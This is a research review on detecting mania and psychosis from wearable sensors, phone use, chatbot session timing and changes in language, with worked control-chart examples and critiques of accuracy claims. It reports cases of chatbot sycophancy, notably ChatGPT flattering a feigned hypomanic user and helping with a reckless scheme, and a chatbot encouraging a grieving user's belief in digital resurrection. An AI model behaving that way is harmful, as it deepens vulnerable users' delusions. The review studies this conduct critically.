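In *Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder*, Lipschitz, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to build a model that would work for ordinary patients, including those who often forget their device. They gave Fitbits to adults with bipolar disorder in Boston and analysed nine months of sleep, movement and heart rate data from 54 of them. Every two weeks, the participants filled in a short questionnaire about symptoms of mania. The model used each fortnight's Fitbit data to recognise whether the score for that same fortnight was above the usual cut-off for probable mania or hypomania.

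The model combines a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees, with an adjustment for each patient. The researchers trained it on the earlier part of each person's record and tested it on the rest. This test is realistic for a patient who has worn the device for months, but it doesn't measure how well the model would work for a new patient, because it would not yet have an adjustment for that person.

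For mania and hypomania, the model had an AUROC of 0.852. Participants scored above the cut-off in only 15 of the 156 fortnights in the test data. The model flagged 12 of those 15 (a sensitivity of 80%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 141 (a specificity of 90.1%). With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

In the study by Lipschitz and colleagues, only 12 of the model's 26 flags were correct, so the likelihood of mania after a flag was 46%. The researchers emphasise the model's accuracy of 89.1%, which is the share of all fortnights it classified correctly. They treat this figure as the likelihood of mania when they argue that a clinician who knew of "an 89% likelihood" would certainly contact the patient. Because high scores were uncommon, a model that never flagged anyone would have had an accuracy of 90.4%. A 46% chance is a much weaker basis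 for action than 89%, though it may still justify a phone call to someone with a known diagnosis.

The labels also came from patients' own answers, which become less reliable as patients lose awareness that they are ill. Heart rate contributed most to the model's results for mania, followed by how efficiently people slept and how much of their sleep was REM (the stage with the most vivid dreams). Chatbot logs don't include heart rate or these sleep measurements.

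### Warnings before an episode starts

*Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 28% to 50% of people with bipolar disorder failed to notice the early signs of an episode. A system that could do better would be valuable, but forecasting an episode has proved much harder than recognizing one that is already under way.

Kim and colleagues, from the same group as Lim and Lee, tried to predict depressive episodes a week ahead, the longest forecast in the review. The AUROC was between 0.565 and 0.581, barely better than guessing. Recall was about 0.75, but with such a low AUROC, this implies that the model also flagged roughly two-thirds of the periods that were not followed by an episode. Circadian phase was again the strongest predictor. Because the study predicted depressive episodes, in patients with bipolar disorder or major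 depression, it doesn't directly show how hard it would be to forecast mania.

Ludwig and colleagues studied the period before mania by following 29 patients for a year with a phone app. A psychologist interviewed each patient every two weeks to establish when episodes began and ended. Few studies have dated episodes so carefully. Eleven patients had a total of 20 manic or hypomanic episodes.

Ludwig and colleagues tested an idea from ecology and climate science called critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. After one short night, for example, a person who is well might sleep normally the next night, while someone close to an episode might sleep badly for several days. If moods work this way, autocorrelation (how closely each day resembles the day before) and variance (how widely the days differ from their average)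 should both increase before an episode. The researchers calculated both over 14-day windows, along with simple averages, and compared the two weeks before each episode with times when the patient was well.

Before mania, the patients walked more, and their wake-up times became more similar from one day to the next. But the variance of their daily steps fell, although the theory predicts a rise. Most of the measures that changed did so in only one of the two weeks. The sleep measures came from the patients' diaries, so they don't show that a phone could detect the same change unaided. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters* (2026), which examined phone data during episodes, also found inconsistent patterns in mania. In that study, simple averages worked better than autocorrelation.

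Ludwig and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.881 for the two weeks before mania, but they say their models are "not truly predictive". Each model learns a separate starting level for every patient from the whole year of data, so it can give high scores to the 11 patients who became manic and low scores to the other 18, even if nothing changes before an episode. A live system could not know in advance who those 11 patients were, but that knowledge alone would give an AUROC of about 0.81 if well days were spread evenly across patients.

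No measure met the researchers' target for clinical usefulness, which was to catch at least half of emerging episodes with a specificity of at least 95%. They estimated that this specificity would mean about one false alarm a month.

Ortiz and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found that the earliest sign of hypomania was greater variability in sleep within a single night, which appeared a median of 3 days before the episode. A change in the variability of activity within the day appeared a median of 2.5 days before. About half of the warnings came later than these medians.

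Jakobsen and colleagues found a much longer lead time. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, a 2025 review, describes how their algorithm compared short stretches of wrist movement with neighbouring ones to find when the pattern changed. It detected changes about 16 days before hypomania and 11 days before depression. However, Ludwig and colleagues note that the study included only eight episodes and that clinicians assessed patients every two months, which may be too seldom to date the start of an episode. If an episode began a week earlier than recorded, the real lead time would be a week shorter. Two or three days is a safer assumption until someone repeats the longer result with more frequent interviews.

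### How a control chart sets its limits

A control chart is a simple way to decide when a person has departed from their own baseline. Factories developed the method to detect when a machine starts making faulty parts. In psychiatry, the baseline comes from a period when the person is well. Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, applied the method to weekly questionnaires about mania and depression. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (2026) extends it to location data from phones.

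Setting up a chart requires recording a measure while the person is well and calculating its mean (*μ*) and standard deviation (*σ*). The simplest kind of chart flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a patient averages 7.5 hours of sleep a night, with a standard deviation of 0.8 hours. Her limits are 7.5 ± 2.4 hours, or 5.1 and 9.9 hours. This chart would not flag a week of 5.5-hour nights, even though that would worry her doctor.

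A more sensitive version tracks a running average that gives recent days more weight. Its full name is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Each day, the chart combines the new value *x* with the previous day's average *z*:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the chart forgets the past. Averages vary less than single days, so the limits can be narrower:

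*μ* ± 3*σ* √(λ / (2 − λ))

With λ at 0.2, the patient's limits become 6.7 and 8.3 hours (7.5 ± 0.8). If she sleeps 5.5 hours a night, her running average falls from 7.5 to 7.1 after the first night, 6.8 after the second and 6.5 after the third. The chart therefore raises a flag after three short nights but not after one. That delay is about as long as the lead time Ortiz and colleagues found. A larger λ would raise the flag sooner but give more weight to a single bad night.

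The limits depend on how regular a person's life is. Someone who works changing shifts has a large standard deviation and therefore wide limits, so the chart may miss a real change.

Tracking more measures also adds false alarms. If a measure follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of ordinary days fall more than three standard deviations from the average, or about one day a year. With 20 unrelated measures, at least one would fall outside that range on about 19 days a year. Real behaviour doesn't fit this calculation exactly, because weekends, holidays and colds affect several days in a row.

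The evidence on accuracy is modest. According to the GPS study, Schreuder and colleagues tried to detect returning depression by tracking repeated emotion ratings on exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) charts. The method had limited sensitivity and moderate accuracy. The same charts could track someone's chatbot use, but no results from patients show which control limits would suit it.

### Calls, texts, screen time and typing

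Most of the signals described so far come from sensors worn on the body. Phone use is closer to what a chatbot company can record, but the evidence linking it to mania is weaker.

Of the phone measures, the number of texts is most consistently linked to manic symptoms. Among 13 outpatients, Beiwinkel and colleagues found that people with more manic symptoms sent more texts. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues found the same in two larger groups. In one of these, patients with more manic symptoms also made and received more calls. The review contradicts itself about calls in the other group. Its results section describes longer calls during mania, but its discussion describes shorter and more frequent ones. Dominiak and colleagues found that patients in manic or mixed states made more calls than they received. All these findings concern symptoms at the time, so they don't show that communication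 increases before an episode.

Ludwig and colleagues found that most measures of phone contact barely changed in the weeks before mania. The average number of outgoing calls, the minutes spent on calls and the number of people contacted were no different in the two weeks before an episode. But missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls varied more from day to day in the final week. The lack of change in most measures fits the team's separate finding that no measure of phone contact reliably indicated manic episodes themselves.

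However, when the researchers combined five call measures into a single score for communicativeness, the average score was clearly higher in both weeks before mania. They suggest that several kinds of contact may rise together, each by too little to be noticeable on its own. This is plausible, but the evidence is one of many comparisons and comes from only 20 episodes. Some of the measures also have no equivalent in chatbot use, because a chatbot always answers and is only one contact.

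Screen time seems to be a better sign of depression than of mania. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues found that patients kept their screens on for longer when depressed. Ludwig and colleagues found that screen time was higher in the week before depression but did not change before mania. Nobody has tested whether patients' chatbot use follows the same pattern, but if it does, a user who starts spending many more hours with a chatbot might be more likely to become depressed than manic.

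Typing research has relied largely on BiAffect, an app from the University of Illinois that replaces a phone's normal keyboard. It records when a person presses a key and what type of key it is, such as a letter or backspace, but not what they write. Researchers can calculate typing speed, pauses between keys and the share of key presses that are corrections.

Both of the conflicting findings on the backspace key come from BiAffect. A small study by Zulueta and colleagues linked mania to less backspacing. In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) studied 128 adults for up to four weeks and linked higher mania ratings to more backspacing. They sorted the participants into three groups, in which backspaces made up about 11%, 18% and 27% of key presses.

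The larger study doesn't settle whether people backspace more when they are manic. Only 14 of its participants had bipolar disorder, and only three of those were among the nine people in the group that backspaced most. The average mania rating among people with a mood disorder was 1.1 on a scale that runs to 60, so hardly anyone was manic. Mania ratings also did not rise steadily with backspacing. Once the researchers allowed for diagnosis and medication, the middle group's ratings differed more from the lowest group's than the highest group's did. The study also compared different people with one another, and some people correct their typing more than others regardless of mood.

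Both findings could be true, but of different patients. Some manic patients may type fast, make more mistakes and correct them, while others may not bother to correct them. A personal baseline would help only if each patient's typing changed in the same way from one episode to the next, which these studies did not show.

Typing seems to track depression better than mania. Zulueta and colleagues linked more severe depression to longer pauses between keystrokes, more typing sessions and more autocorrection. Stange and colleagues found that unstable typing speed predicted later symptoms of depression but not of mania. Cao and colleagues used BiAffect data to recognise bipolar depression with 90% accuracy.

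A chatbot company wouldn't have most of these measures unless its app recorded individual key presses. Otherwise, it receives only the finished message, after the user has made any corrections.

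## What the timing and length of chatbot sessions can show

Night use looks like the most promising usage signal in a chatbot company's logs for detecting mania, because changes in sleep are the best-supported sign in research on phones and wearables. So far, though, researchers have linked night use only to depression, and the link is weak. No published study appears to have measured how people's chatbot use changes as a manic or psychotic episode begins.

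### What the logs contain and what they miss

The table lists the main measures that a company could calculate. The last two columns are inference.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change might mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night share | Messages sent between, say, 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., as a share of all messages | Less sleep | Shift work, a new baby, travel |
| Longest daily gap | Longest stretch in 24 hours without a message | If the gap is short, little unbroken sleep | Two people sharing an account |
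| Days without a night break | Days on which the longest gap is under, say, four hours | A night of almost no sleep | The same, or a deadline |
| Session length | Time from the first message of a session to the last | Racing thoughts, or difficulty stopping | A long piece of work |
| Messages per day | A simple count | More energy and talkativeness | A new job or hobby |
| Silence | Days since the last message | Withdrawal, or a stay in hospital | A holiday, or a switch to another chatbot |

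The log contains only separate messages, so the company has to decide how long a pause ends a session. Suppose a user writes at 10.50 p.m., 11.05 p.m., 11.50 p.m. and 12.10 a.m. If any pause of more than 30 minutes ends a session, the user had two sessions, of 15 and 20 minutes. If the cut-off is an hour, the user had one session of 80 minutes.

The longest gap between messages each day is the closest thing to a sleep measurement in a chatbot log. If a person's messages are never more than three hours apart over a day and a night, they can't have slept more than three hours at a stretch. This works only for people who write very often. A long gap is weak evidence of sleep, since the person may have been awake and using another app. A wristband would have detected that they were awake.

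Sharing an account can make people seem to sleep less than they do. If one partner writes until 2 a.m. and the other starts at 5 a.m., the log looks like that of one person who barely sleeps. Tasks the chatbot runs automatically overnight would give the same impression unless the company counted only messages the user typed.

The company also needs to know the user's local time. London is usually five hours ahead of New York. If a Londoner flies to New York and the system keeps using London time, everything she writes there between 6 p.m. and midnight will count as night use.

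### Night use and depressive symptoms

The best evidence on night use comes from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania study of 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the US, UK and Canada. The participants answered the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms. The PHQ-8 does not diagnose depression, and it does not measure mania or psychosis.

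People with scores of 10 or more had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. The two averages were about a third of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.36), so the groups overlap heavily. If night share followed a bell curve in both groups, it alone would distinguish them with an AUROC of only about 0.60. This is a rough estimate because the real distributions are probably lopsided.

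The difference does not seem to come from age, gender or how much people used ChatGPT, because it was still 4.6 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for characteristics like these. The two groups had also used ChatGPT about equally, with a median of 101 conversations in the group with more symptoms and 106 in the other. The researchers list shift work, caring for others and insomnia as possible explanations, but they had no data on them.

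For a detector, an important question is whether night use rises when symptoms do. The study did not follow changes in symptoms, but one of its checks gives a clue. The researchers repeated the comparison using only recent conversations:

| Conversations included | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Last 90 days | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Last 30 days | 9.1% | 14.3% |
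| Last 14 days | 9.4% | 14.5% |

The gap was almost the same in the two weeks that the questionnaire asked about as in the whole history, which covered 13 active months for the typical participant. If night use rose and fell with symptoms, the gap should have been wider in those two weeks. The people with more symptoms may usually stay up late, or may have been depressed for a long time. In either case, a system that looked for changes from each person's baseline might have flagged nothing.

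Most people's logs in the same check contained few recent conversations. Participants with any conversations in the last 14 days had a median of seven, and 128 of the 766 had none, even though the survey was open only to people who said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. Those 128 may have overestimated how often they used it, deleted some chats or used another account.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that people with more symptoms devoted a larger share of their conversations to mental health (5.7% versus 3.1%) and used words such as "I" and "me" more often. They also had these conversations in more of their months of data. A language model assigned the topics, and nobody had validated its labels against clinical judgements.

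The researchers then tried to predict from people's words alone who had scored 10 or more. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591, a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. This means it flagged about 279 people, of whom 95 had high scores, and missed another 100 people with high scores. About a quarter of participants had high scores, so flagging people at random would have given a precision of 0.255. The researchers concluded that the model was much too weak for screening.

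Mania might be easier than depression to detect from the timing of chatbot sessions. A depressed person who can't sleep may lie in bed without touching a phone, while a manic person often has the energy to start a project at 3 a.m. But this is a guess, and a finding about depression can't confirm it or rule it out.

### Reports of heavy use and lost sleep

Most of what researchers know about chatbot use during mania and psychosis comes from individual accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected reports through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience noted which features each report described and found delusional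 beliefs in 102 (55.1%).

| Feature | Users' own reports | Reports by others | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| Lost sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| Mania | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |

"Intensive use" meant using a chatbot for most waking hours, or having repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or went on overnight. A company could quite easily find such use in its logs.

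The figures for intensive use and lost sleep are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no questions about either, and raters could count them only if someone mentioned them unprompted. The figure for first illness is unreliable because the raters often disagreed about it. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35, compared with 0.80 for lost sleep. Nobody checked any of the reports against medical records.

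Medical records avoid some of these problems, but they rarely describe how people use chatbots. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings, and found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. Chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Fewer than five cases mainly involved mania, hypomania or a mixed state. The notes of 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness.

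Clinicians had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the records probably missed many cases. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the research group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, a summary of the study. The researchers stress that they have not shown chatbots caused the harm.

Neither study can show how accurate a flag for heavy use would be. To calculate specificity, researchers need to know how many people use chatbots just as heavily and stay well, and harm reports don't include those people. Suppose that 23% of people who become ill use a chatbot intensively beforehand. Intensive use would be a strong warning sign if only 1% of people who stay well did the same, but it wouldn't indicate a higher risk if 23% of them did.

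They can't give the sensitivity either. People may be more likely to blame a chatbot, and to fill in a form about it, if they or someone close to them used it all night. Someone who became manic after 20 minutes of use a day might never make the connection.

### A first episode that began with no baseline

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who began using ChatGPT after being on call, when she had what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". She used it partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. She had never had mania or psychosis, but she had a history of depression and anxiety and took a prescription stimulant for ADHD.

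She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot. Its replies included a warning that it could never replace her brother, but also a claim that "digital resurrection" tools were emerging, and she became convinced that she could talk to him. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where she was agitated, spoke rapidly and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with treatment, and she went home after seven days.

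Three months later, after she lost sleep during air travel, the delusions came back. By then she had stopped taking an antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She spent three more days in hospital. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis that lack of sleep helped bring on.

A night-use detector would probably have worked poorly in this case. She seems to have started using the chatbot only after she had already lost sleep, so the company had no earlier record to compare with. Even a simple rule that flagged a whole night of messages would have given only a few hours' warning. By the second episode the company had about three months of history, but she worked on call and had just travelled, and either can lead someone who is well to use a chatbot at night.

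Other cases may develop more slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on assessing the safety of chatbots, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks. It suggests that compulsive use and disrupted sleep may come first. This view is based on clinical experience and published cases, and nobody has yet measured how often the sequence occurs.

### Heavy use as a sign, a cause or both

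Psychiatrists don't know whether heavy chatbot use is a result of these episodes or helps to cause them. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González interviewed Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who wrote up the case. Sarma compares heavy use to a patient taking a lot of showers when becoming manic, which is a symptom of the mania but doesn't cause it. Chatbot use might be like that, or it might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might also make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already prone to it.

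Østergaard has suggested several ways in which a chatbot could prolong or worsen mania:

- Its enthusiastic replies could raise an already elated mood and inflated self-esteem.
- It answers at once and follows every change of subject, so it could keep up with racing thoughts when a friend would tire.
- It could encourage sexual behaviour that the person would later regret.
- It is available all night, so it could cost the person even more sleep.

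To illustrate the idea, Østergaard opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. The chatbot praised his energy, helped him plan an astrology-based cryptocurrency and, when he pretended to be pursuing an affair, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress. When he dropped the act and asked about the risks, it described them well. Østergaard acknowledges that he set out to prove a point and may have steered the chatbot's replies. One staged conversation also can't show what happens to people who are really manic.

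If he is right, night use and mania would make each other worse. A manic person sleeps less and so has more hours to spend with the chatbot, which then keeps them awake longer. Night use would increase as the episode worsened, making the episode easier to detect, though perhaps only once it was well under way.

Whether chatbot use contributes to mania also affects what a company could achieve by responding to warning signs. If use is only a symptom, encouraging someone to log off at 2 a.m. may not help their mania. If it is partly a cause, the same response could shorten the episode, and companies would have a reason to discourage very long nights of use even without knowing who was ill. The detector's accuracy would also be harder to measure, because an episode prevented by the response would look like a false alarm.

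Better evidence may come from a study that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford planned to start in 2026. They intend to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health and treatment records. According to López González, they hope to find markers that could predict a crisis.

### One user's baseline

Suppose a company started flagging unusual night use today. In this invented example, a user starts about 60 conversations a week, and over several months the weekly share at night has averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A control chart of the kind researchers have used for mood ratings would set the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at 22%, and the system would flag any week above that.

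| Week | Conversations | At night | Night share | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 60 | 6 | 10% | No |
| Exams | 90 | 27 | 30% | Yes |
| Newborn baby | 40 | 14 | 35% | Yes |
| Night shifts | 60 | 24 | 40% | Yes |
| London to New York, clock not updated | 60 | 25 | 42% | Yes |
| Holiday from work | 16 | 4 | 25% | Yes |
| Manic, writing day and night | 200 | 36 | 18% | No |

The last two rows show a weakness of measuring night use as a share. On holiday, the user has fewer night conversations than usual, but the share rises because she has stopped using the chatbot for work. In the manic week, she has six times as many night conversations as usual, but the share stays under the limit because her daytime use has grown too. A count of night conversations would flag the manic week and not the holiday, but it would still flag the exams, the baby, the night shifts and the trip.

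A company could update each user's baseline automatically, so that a new parent's changed hours would count as normal after a month or two. But the baseline would also adapt to an illness that developed over several months, as a first psychosis often does. Waiting for two unusual weeks in a row would prevent some false alarms, such as those caused by short trips. However, the alert could then come too late for hypomania, where two or three days of warning seem realistic and even a one-week wait would be too long.

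False alarms would occur even if nobody had exams, babies or night shifts. On a bell curve, 0.135% of values are more than three standard deviations above the average. Flagging those values each week among a million users whose lives never changed would produce about 1,350 false alarms a week, or 70,000 a year.

Even that figure is optimistic, because night shares can't fall below zero and so have a longer tail on the high side than a bell curve does. If a user had 56 conversations a week, each with an independent 10% chance of being at night, the standard deviation would be 4 points, as in the example. The share would then exceed 22% by chance in about 0.3% of weeks, or roughly 3,000 false flags per million users each week.

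Few people use a chatbot enough to have such a stable baseline. Participants in the Pennsylvania study who had used ChatGPT in the past two weeks typically had three or four conversations a week. If one of four conversations is at night, the night share is already 25%. Chance alone would give that user's weekly night share a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would put the limit at 55%, so the system would flag the user only if at least three of the four conversations were at night. It would miss almost any change in someone who uses the chatbot that little. The company could average over a month instead of a week, but the warning would then often come too late.

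### A system already in use

OpenAI already uses activity patterns to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it changes how ChatGPT behaves based on the estimate. It announced the rollout of the model that does this in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses the times of day when someone is usually active, their usage over time, the age of the account and the age they have stated. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that people talk about.

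If the model estimates that someone is under 18, the system automatically moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced this version in August 2026. An adult whose account is moved gets an email and a prompt in the app, and can reverse the change by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. The account keeps working in the meantime.

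The help page describes the system as "not perfect", and news outlets have reported errors in both directions. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News. This implies a sensitivity of about 88%. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom felt that having to prove their age invaded their privacy. Without knowing how often the system misclassifies adults, one can't calculate what share of its flags are correct. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that it is also unclear how well the system detects teenagers who gave a false age.

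OpenAI's age prediction shows that a company can monitor usage patterns on a very large scale and change the chatbot's behaviour in response. It is not evidence that timing works well by itself, because the model combines timing with other signals and OpenAI has not said how much each contributes.

Mania and psychosis would also be much harder to detect than age. According to The Decoder, about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so minors are common among its users. Age also changes slowly and predictably, while a manic episode can begin within days. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age with a passport, but a user wrongly flagged as manic has no similar proof, and one who really is manic may object just as confidently.

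## What changes in a user's language can show

People with psychosis write and speak somewhat differently when they are more ill, but the differences are small and vary between patients. In one of the few attempts to predict relapse from patients' own posts, a model flagged most of the months before a relapse but also most of the healthy months. There is less evidence for mania. The two most detailed studies of real chatbot logs cover the same 19 people, all of whom had shown signs of delusions.

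### Three ways to measure drift

The simplest way to measure language drift is to count words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has word lists for dozens of categories, such as anger, work and hearing, and calculates what share of a text's words fall into each. If 1% of someone's words are usually about work and this month only 0.3% are, their writing has drifted.

Coherence scores measure how closely each sentence relates to the one before. A language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two sentences, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

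similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

A value near 1 means two neighbouring sentences are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The text's coherence score is the average over all such pairs. People whose thoughts jump about tend to score low, but so do people who change topic between questions, for example from train times to cooking.

A more direct method is to have a language model score each message against a code, which is a written definition of something to look for. Moore and colleagues gave a model the definition, up to 12 examples of messages that did or didn't fit it, the message to be scored and the three messages before it. The model scored how well the message fit the definition from 0 to 10, and for most codes the researchers counted 7 or more as a match. Each score covers a single message, so to measure drift, a company would have to compare how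 often a user's messages match now with how often they matched before.

This invented example gives a typical message from one user in each of three weeks, with invented coherence and delusion scores.

| Week | Message | Hearing words | Coherence | Delusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can you shorten this email to my manager? The meeting moved to Thursday. | 0 of 13 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | I keep hearing the same song everywhere. It was on the bus and in the shop. | 2 of 16 | 0.50 | 2 |
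| 3 | The song is a message for me. Thursday is blue. They changed the buses so I would listen. | 2 of 18 | 0.12 | 8 |

Suppose the user's weekly coherence has averaged 0.48 over the past six months, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A control chart with limits three standard deviations from the average would flag any week below 0.18, including the third. The delusion score also passes its cut-off that week. The count of words about hearing rises a week earlier, but it would rise just as much for someone who had bought concert tickets.

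All three measures would give the same results if the third message came from a short story. If the user had mentioned the story ten messages earlier, a model that received only the last three messages would lack that context.

### Facebook posts before a relapse

Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, collected 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 young people with recent-onset psychotic disorders, all of whom had been readmitted to hospital at least once for a relapse. The researchers compared posts from the month before each readmission with posts from the patients' other months, which they called periods of relative health.

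Before a relapse, words about hearing rose from 2.4 to 6.6 per 1,000, and swear words doubled from 1.7 to 3.4. Words about work halved, from 16.4 to 8.2 per 1,000, and words about health fell from 9.2 to 2.3. These changes are plausible, since patients may be hearing voices, growing irritable and withdrawing from work. But the researchers compared dozens of categories, so some differences may be due to chance. They point out that people with depression or suicidal thoughts use more negative words too, so the changes may not be specific to psychosis.

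The changes are also small in absolute terms. Someone who writes 1,000 words to a chatbot in a week would go from about two hearing words to about seven, and a single message about a noisy neighbour could cause the same increase.

The researchers then trained a model on healthy months and had it flag months that looked different. They treated health, not relapse, as the positive class, so the published accuracy figures are easy to misread. Their "specificity" of 0.71 is the share of pre-relapse months that the model flagged, which is normally called sensitivity. Their "sensitivity" of 0.38 is the share of healthy months that it left unflagged.

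| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before a relapse | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| Healthy month | 45 | 27 | 72 |

The model flagged 71% of the months before a relapse and 63% of the healthy ones. Of its 80 flags, 35 (44%) were correct. But pre-relapse months made up 40% of the test data and only 6% of the full dataset. At that 6% share, about 7% of flags would be correct, hardly better than the 6% expected from choosing months at random.

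Some later reviews repeat the reversed labels. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a 2022 review, reported 90% sensitivity for one version of the model and suggested that such a tool could help doctors detect relapse earlier. That version caught only 2 of the 49 relapses. Ghelfi and colleagues also list a sensitivity of 0.71 as a specificity, and it is the lowest specificity in their review.

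Some of the false alarms may have been real warnings. The researchers found information in the patient's medical record for 20 of the 45 wrongly flagged months, and in 18 of those 20 the record described psychotic symptoms that had not led to a hospital stay. However, they checked only the months the model got wrong. Many people with a recent psychotic disorder have some symptoms between admissions, so the notes for correctly unflagged months might have looked much the same.

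### Searches and other platforms

Google searches are more like chatbot messages than Facebook posts are, because people type both searches and chatbot messages to get an answer. *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) compared searches from the four weeks before a relapse admission with searches from the four weeks after discharge. The data covered 42 periods of illness and 51 of relative health from 38 patients.

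The two best models each had an AUROC of 0.71. One caught only 26% of the periods of illness. The other caught 53%, and 63% of its flags were correct, in data where 45% of all periods involved illness. Before a relapse, patients typed shorter queries and used more words about hearing and anger. The paper is inconsistent about how much they searched. The text describes fewer searches as admission approached, but a table shows an average of 168 queries in the four weeks before admission and 97 in the four weeks after discharge.

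The choice of comparison may explain some of the results. In the search study, as on Facebook, patients used fewer health words before a relapse. But the difference could come from a rise in health searches after discharge, since people who have just left hospital with a new prescription have good reason to look up side effects.

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, report a slightly higher average AUROC of 0.749, but for a different task. They collected up to six months of posts from 141 patients before a hospital stay and from 127 healthy volunteers, and trained models to distinguish the two groups. The result doesn't show that anyone's writing changed before they went into hospital, because a model could distinguish the groups by recognizing signs of schizophrenia that are present all the time. It could also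 use other differences between the groups, such as sex, since 63% of the patients were male, compared with 30% of the volunteers.

For a chatbot company, the more useful finding is that a model trained on one platform worked poorly on another. When the researchers trained it on one of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and tested it on another, the average AUROC fell to 0.533, close to guessing. The same person also wrote very differently on different platforms. Among patients who used all three, the average similarity between one person's data on Facebook and on Instagram was 0.23, lower than the similarity between different people on either platform (0.51 and 0.37).

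A model trained on Facebook posts would therefore probably fail on chatbot logs. A similar problem could arise within a single account. Someone who has used a chatbot only for spreadsheets and then asks it about a divorce will seem to have changed a great deal, and a personal baseline built from the spreadsheet messages will make the change look larger.

### What speech studies add

Speech studies can measure change more precisely, because clinicians record patients' speech and rate their symptoms at about the same time. In *Changes in speech reflect changes in psychotic symptom severity*, Just, Pandey and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 95 patients in Berlin, 65 of whom gave a second interview six months later. Patients whose symptoms had worsened tended to say less, and their neighbouring sentences tended to be less similar. Two weighted combinations of eight language measures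 together explained 15.7% of the variation in how symptoms changed.

The measures were better at predicting negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and saying little, than delusions and hallucinations, which are what a relapse detector mainly needs to pick up. The study had no healthy comparison group, so the researchers could not tell how much people's speech normally varies between two interviews. On average the patients said less at the second interview, even though their symptoms had improved, possibly because they remembered the questions.

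Coherence doesn't always fall as psychosis worsens. For *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms*, Tang, Spilka and colleagues (2025) recorded 66 patients up to four times, starting soon after they entered hospital. Patients' sentences were closer in meaning when their thinking was more disorganised, perhaps because they repeated themselves, but further apart when their hallucinations were worse. A detector therefore can't rely on coherence changing in one direction, and the same is true of patients' movement.

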